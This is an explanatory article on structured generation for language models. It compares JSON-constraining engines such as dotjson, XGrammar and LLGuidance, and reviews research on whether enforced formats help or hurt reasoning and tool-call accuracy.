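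.txt also wrote the tests, and a single failed case is enough for a feature to count as unsound. For example, XGrammar failed on text patterns because of a line break and a quotation mark, which few programmers would put in a pattern. Twelve of the 59 features, such as titles and comments, place no restriction on the output, so both engines support them automatically. Still, the general finding is credible because Geng and colleagues, who had no stake in dotjson, had found the same weakness in XGrammar a year earlier.

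In a later .txt experiment, *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Picard compared the masks themselves by running dotjson, LLGuidance and XGrammar on 5,047 schemas from the same benchmark and finding tokens on which they disagreed. For each of these tokens, an engine that had allowed it continued to the end of the document, and a separate program checked the result. If the document was valid, the engines that had rejected the token were wrong. Otherwise, the engine that had allowed it was wrong.

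| Engine | Schemas it could not prepare | Valid tokens rejected | Invalid tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| LLGuidance | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

These totals are less dramatic than they look, because an engine can be wrong about thousands of tokens at a single point in a document. dotjson's zeros also leave out nearly 3.4 million departures from the standard that seemed deliberate to Picard, and the method can't detect an error that all three engines share. The pattern is still plausible. XGrammar accepted almost every schema and then allowed many invalid tokens, whereas LLGuidance mostly erred by being too strict. Picard didn't test Outlines.

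### Complete enforcement

When .txt opened its hosted service in 2026, it promised to enforce a customer's "complete JSON Schema" and told programmers to delete their validation code. In January, dotjson had still rejected conditional rules, such as requiring a card number when someone pays by card. The company had said a month earlier, in the case study published by JSON Schema, that it was working on these, and it soon delivered most of them. In July, its *Supported JSON Schema Features* listed conditional rules, exclusions and rules that make one field require another.

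The word "complete" was still an exaggeration. The service couldn't require the items in an array to be unique, or apply an additional schema when a certain field was present. A request that used either feature failed with an error, so the customer could tell it wasn't supported.

The service is less open about how it handles `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives. By default, .txt treats it as `anyOf`, which also permits values that match more than one. If the alternatives are "a whole number" and "a number of at least 0", the value 2 matches both and should fail, but dotjson permits it. Shepherd argued that most programmers who write `oneOf` want `anyOf`, which is probably true, and dotjson has a setting that rejects `oneOf` instead. Still, the default is the kind of silent failure that .txt criticises in its competitors.

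### What .txt sells

.txt's commercial engines are dotjson for JSON, dotgrammar for other grammars and dotlambda for tool calls. dotjson is a library that inference software can call from C++ or Python to get its masks. .txt also has a hosted service, which runs on servers operated by Doubleword, an inference company. The service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so an existing program needs only a new address and key. .txt's documentation lists five open models, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Doubleword's own customers can also use the engine, and .txt says they pay by the token.

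Companies that prefer to run models in their own Amazon account can get the software through the AWS Marketplace. *Generate structured output from LLMs with Dottxt Outlines in AWS* (Louf, 2026), written jointly with Amazon, calls the software Outlines, the name of the open library. But the deployment examples from .txt (2025) use dotjson, the commercial engine, which a reader could easily mistake for the free one.

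By November 2026, .txt's home page focused on tool calls. The company aims dotlambda at companies that serve models, laboratories that train them, and makers of devices that run them offline. Its main evidence is OpenRouter's error rates. Across 48 models, the worst provider of a model typically failed 30 times as often as the best. Since both were running the same weights (the numbers that training produces), much of the gap probably comes from the serving software and settings.

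OpenRouter's *Provider Variance* describes how the marketplace checks that each tool call is valid JSON, names a tool the program offered, and matches that tool's schema. Structured generation can enforce all three.

Better masks can't prevent every broken tool call. Each family of models marks the start and end of a tool call in its own way. The grammar engine needs these markers to apply the schema at the right point, and a separate program in the server needs them to extract the finished call. The Typical Set points out that different teams maintain the two programs and release them on different schedules. After a new model comes out, the server may therefore mishandle a call that the model wrote correctly.

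## Whether a forced format makes answers better or worse

### How a mask can favour the wrong answer

Masking one token at a time can distort the relative probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a format allows only "ab" and "cd". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "c" 40% of the time. After "a", it gives "b" a probability of 1%, and after "c", it gives "d" a probability of 90%. The mask changes nothing at the first step, because both letters can lead to a valid answer. But if the software picks "a", the mask leaves only "b", whose probability rises from 1% to 100%.

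| Answer | Model writing freely | Model with a mask | Share of the model's valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| cd | 36% | 40% | 98.4% |

Masking therefore produces "ab" most of the time, although the model itself is 60 times as likely to write "cd". The mask checks only that a valid ending exists, not how probable it is. To get the last column right, the software would have to weight each first letter by the total probability of all its valid endings, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical.

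One exact method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid answers. That takes fewer than three attempts on average here, but could take a huge number with a demanding format. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to approximate the last column with less computation by learning from repeated samples. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), it reaches the correct probabilities only as the number of samples grows without limit.

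*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed another approximation. The software writes several drafts at once, reduces a draft's weight when the mask discards much of the model's probability, and replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. With ten drafts in the example, about six would start with "a" and four with "c". The six would have a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the four 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so "cd" would get 98% of the total. Lew and colleagues say the method needs about as much computation as beam search, which also runs the model on several drafts. *GrammarRL* instead does the extra computation during training, by keeping the mask on while the model learns from rewards for complete answers.

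### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

Most of the public argument has been about reasoning tasks. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (school maths problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking a series of swaps). In four other tasks, the models classified texts or chose a diagnosis. The models answered in ordinary text, in a format requested by the prompt, or in JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure valid JSON. In another condition, a model answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format.

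Stricter formats generally lowered scores on the reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in ordinary text and 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23%, but 60% of its JSON couldn't be parsed, so masking would probably have prevented much of the drop. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better, most clearly for Gemini on a task with 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggested that limiting the possible answers reduced errors.

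.txt, which sells structured generation, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues had given the models different prompts for free and structured answers. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. Kurt also objected to the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the final answers. The score for free text depended heavily on the extraction method. On one set of recorded Last Letter answers, Llama scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a few looser patterns.

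Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with new prompts. Structured generation raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.78 on GSM8K, from 0.73 to 0.77 on Last Letter and from 0.41 to 0.44 on Shuffled Objects. These results undermine the claim of a large loss, but they are weak evidence of a gain. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so the four-point gain is about six answers. Kurt's schema also required exactly four capital letters, which gave the software information about the answer as well as its format.

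Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's enforced schemas and found much smaller gaps. The model scored about three points lower on GSM8K than when it answered in ordinary text, one point lower on Shuffled Objects, and three points higher on Last Letter.

### Why the order of fields matters

A language model writes from left to right, so written reasoning can help an answer only if it comes first. In Tam and colleagues' Last Letter test, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before writing out any reasoning.

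Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found the same problem in Google's software. Gemini 1.5 Flash at first scored more than ten points lower on every task when a schema was enforced. Google's Python library was sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" ahead of "reasoning". Castillo confirmed this with 100 random schemas and renamed "answer" to "solution" so that the reasoning came first. Google later released a new library that seems to have fixed the fault.

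With the new name, the scores nearly recovered on two tasks. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini's score on GSM8K was 93.71% in ordinary text and 93.03% with an enforced schema, and on Last Letter it was 82.67% and 81.33%. On Shuffled Objects, it fell from 97.15% to 86.18%. With three examples in the prompt, Gemini still scored only 84.96% on that task with the enforced schema, compared with 98.37% when the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it. Both conditions used JSON, so JSON alone can't explain that gap. Google's enforcement may be responsible, but Castillo couldn't inspect it, and it may not work like Outlines.

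Outlines fixes the order of fields, so a programmer only has to list the reasoning field first to make the model reason before it answers. The limit on the reasoning's length also has to be high enough. In an earlier GSM8K test, .txt's *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance* reported that all eight models improved when the reasoning could run to 700 characters. With limits of 300 or 500, the gains were smaller and sometimes disappeared.

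### Newer models and free reasoning

The models in that dispute are now old. Many current models reason in a separate block of text before they answer, and the software can apply the mask only to the answer.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open and four closed models on maths, science and logic questions, comparing free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On average, every open model did worse with a required format. Requesting a format without enforcing it lowered the open models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with the mask lowered them by another 1.6. This suggests that distortion like that in the "ab" and "cd" example is a fairly small part of the problem.

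The models also tended to write less when they had to follow a format. Of about 110,000 structured answers, 71% were shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question, and correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Letting the open models reason before the formatted answer significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Writing a free answer first and reformatting it in a second call improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

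Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two newer closed models, did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text, even without separate reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but enforced XML cut its maths score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The enforcement caused the drop, since the model did almost as well as in free text when the prompt only requested XML. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) disagrees with Lee and colleagues more generally and blames the mask rather than the request.

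Another study, *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), found that Haiku 4.5's score on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. The schema required a long list of fields, including a check of each step, and many answers ran out of tokens before finishing. When Haiku reasoned freely and added the JSON afterwards, it recovered about 80% of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing with the same schema, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems. These tests mostly asked for JSON in the prompt rather than enforcing it with a mask.

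Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, did both steps in a single call, using software built on Outlines. The model writes freely until it produces its end-of-text token, and then the software turns on the mask and has it add a JSON answer. Llama 3 8B solved 78% of the GSM8K problems this way, compared with 49% when it had to reason inside JSON. The JSON added only 5 to 20 tokens. A version that also turned the mask on at the first opening brace often cut the reasoning short.

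Most of the same researchers then tested the effect of the mask alone by keeping the prompt and the required format the same. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reported that the mask maintained or improved accuracy across eleven open models. They also proved that, once the reasoning is fixed, a mask can't make a correct answer less likely if that answer fits the format. This is because the mask divides the answer's original probability by the share of probability it keeps at each step, and that share can't exceed 1.

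The "ab" and "cd" example is consistent with this proof, but it also shows that a mask can do much worse than repeated free attempts. If "cd" is correct, the model gets it 36% of the time in a single free attempt and 40% with a mask. If the software instead discarded invalid answers and tried again until one was valid, it would get "cd" 98% of the time.

The measured gains also depend on what counts as an error. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 87% on GSM8K with a mask, largely because the strict scoring rejected almost all the JSON it wrote without one. The scoring rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block, though a few lines of code could have extracted it. Llama 3 8B's result on Last Letter is more informative. After free reasoning, enforcing JSON left its score at 53.6%, but also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. The extra rule stopped the model from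 dropping a letter or adding a space when it copied an answer it had already worked out.

Free reasoning can also leave a model with no answer. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that a format guarantee applies only if the model finishes reasoning before it runs out of tokens. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B a total of 256 tokens with its reasoning mode on, the model used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4% on GSM8K.

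### A test on tool calls

Tool calls are a more favourable case for structured generation, because the schema often lists the acceptable values. In *Structured Generation for Tool Calling*, Picard tested .txt's commercial engine, dotlambda, on the live_multiple part of BFCL, a standard tool-calling benchmark. In live_multiple, the model must pick the right tool from several and fill in its arguments. Picard compared each model with and without dotlambda, and allowed up to two retries when a call couldn't be read or broke the tool's schema.

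dotlambda reduced the failure rate by more than 10% for every model. This is probably a relative figure, so a failure rate of 20% would fall to below 18%. Retries recovered few of the failed calls without dotlambda, particularly for the smallest model:

| Model | Calls retried | Retries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 161 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 | 8 |

Picard calls these retries re-rolls, meaning new attempts at the same task. A program that shows the model its error message might recover more. dotlambda also reduced generated tokens by 10 to 20%, and coalescence raised the reduction to about 65%, though the time saved would be smaller.

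.txt reports on its home page that Qwen3-0.6B rises from 46.9% to 55.1% on BFCL "with no repair retries". It doesn't say which part of the benchmark it used, so the figures may not come from Picard's test. They would be compatible with that test, since the failure rate falls from 53.1% to 44.9%, a relative drop of about 15%, and none of that model's retries had succeeded.

One of Picard's examples shows how a schema can correct a value. A user asked for rock songs "from the '19" on the album *We Are Not Your Kind*. The tool accepted only the years 2010 to 2019, or "dontcare" for no preference. Qwen3-4B chose 1991 when it wrote freely. With dotlambda, any year had to begin with "20", and the model completed it correctly as 2019. The list helped because it included 2019 and excluded 1991. If the user had wanted a song from 1991, the same list would have ruled out the right year.

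### Valid answers that are false

A schema can't catch a wrong value that it permits. *Brief Is Better* (2026) restricted two small models to the names of real functions, so they couldn't invent one. When the models didn't reason first, the smaller one still chose the wrong function 24.5% of the time, and the larger one 9.5%.

In December 2025, Lijin argued in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* that a schema can also hide a problem the model would otherwise have reported. If someone uploads a photo of an elephant to a program that reads receipts, a model writing freely can point out that this isn't a receipt. A schema that requires a shop, a date and a total gives the model no place to say so, and the program receives a well-formed receipt with meaningless values. Lijin works for Boundary, which develops BAML, an open-source tool that competes with structured generation by extracting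 data from free text.

Lijin's main demonstration was weaker. GPT-5.2 read the quantity of bananas on a real receipt as 1 with an enforced schema and correctly as 0.46 without one, but Lijin asked the model to explain its reasoning first only in the test without a schema. Castillo, commenting on Hacker News as dcastm, called the comparison unfair and reported very similar results for free and structured answers when the model could use thinking tokens. Lijin added a note accepting .txt's criticism of Tam and colleagues and admitting that the original tagline was too "clickbait". Lijin also cited an older Boundary test in which GPT-4o scored 93.63% on BFCL with Boundary's parser and 91.37% with enforced schemas.

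The usual reply to the elephant problem is to write a better schema, which can allow `null` where a receipt has no total, or accept either a receipt or an error message. Lijin anticipated this and objected that programmers can't foresee every kind of error, and that listing many possible errors in the prompt makes a model report them too often. A single free-text error field would address much of the first objection, because the programmer wouldn't have to list the errors in advance. The second objection is plausible, but Lijin gave no measurements to support it.

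An error option also has to be available before the model begins writing a receipt, because after that the mask may prevent it from switching to an error message. A programmer can reduce this risk by letting the model reason first, or by making the first field record whether the image shows a receipt.
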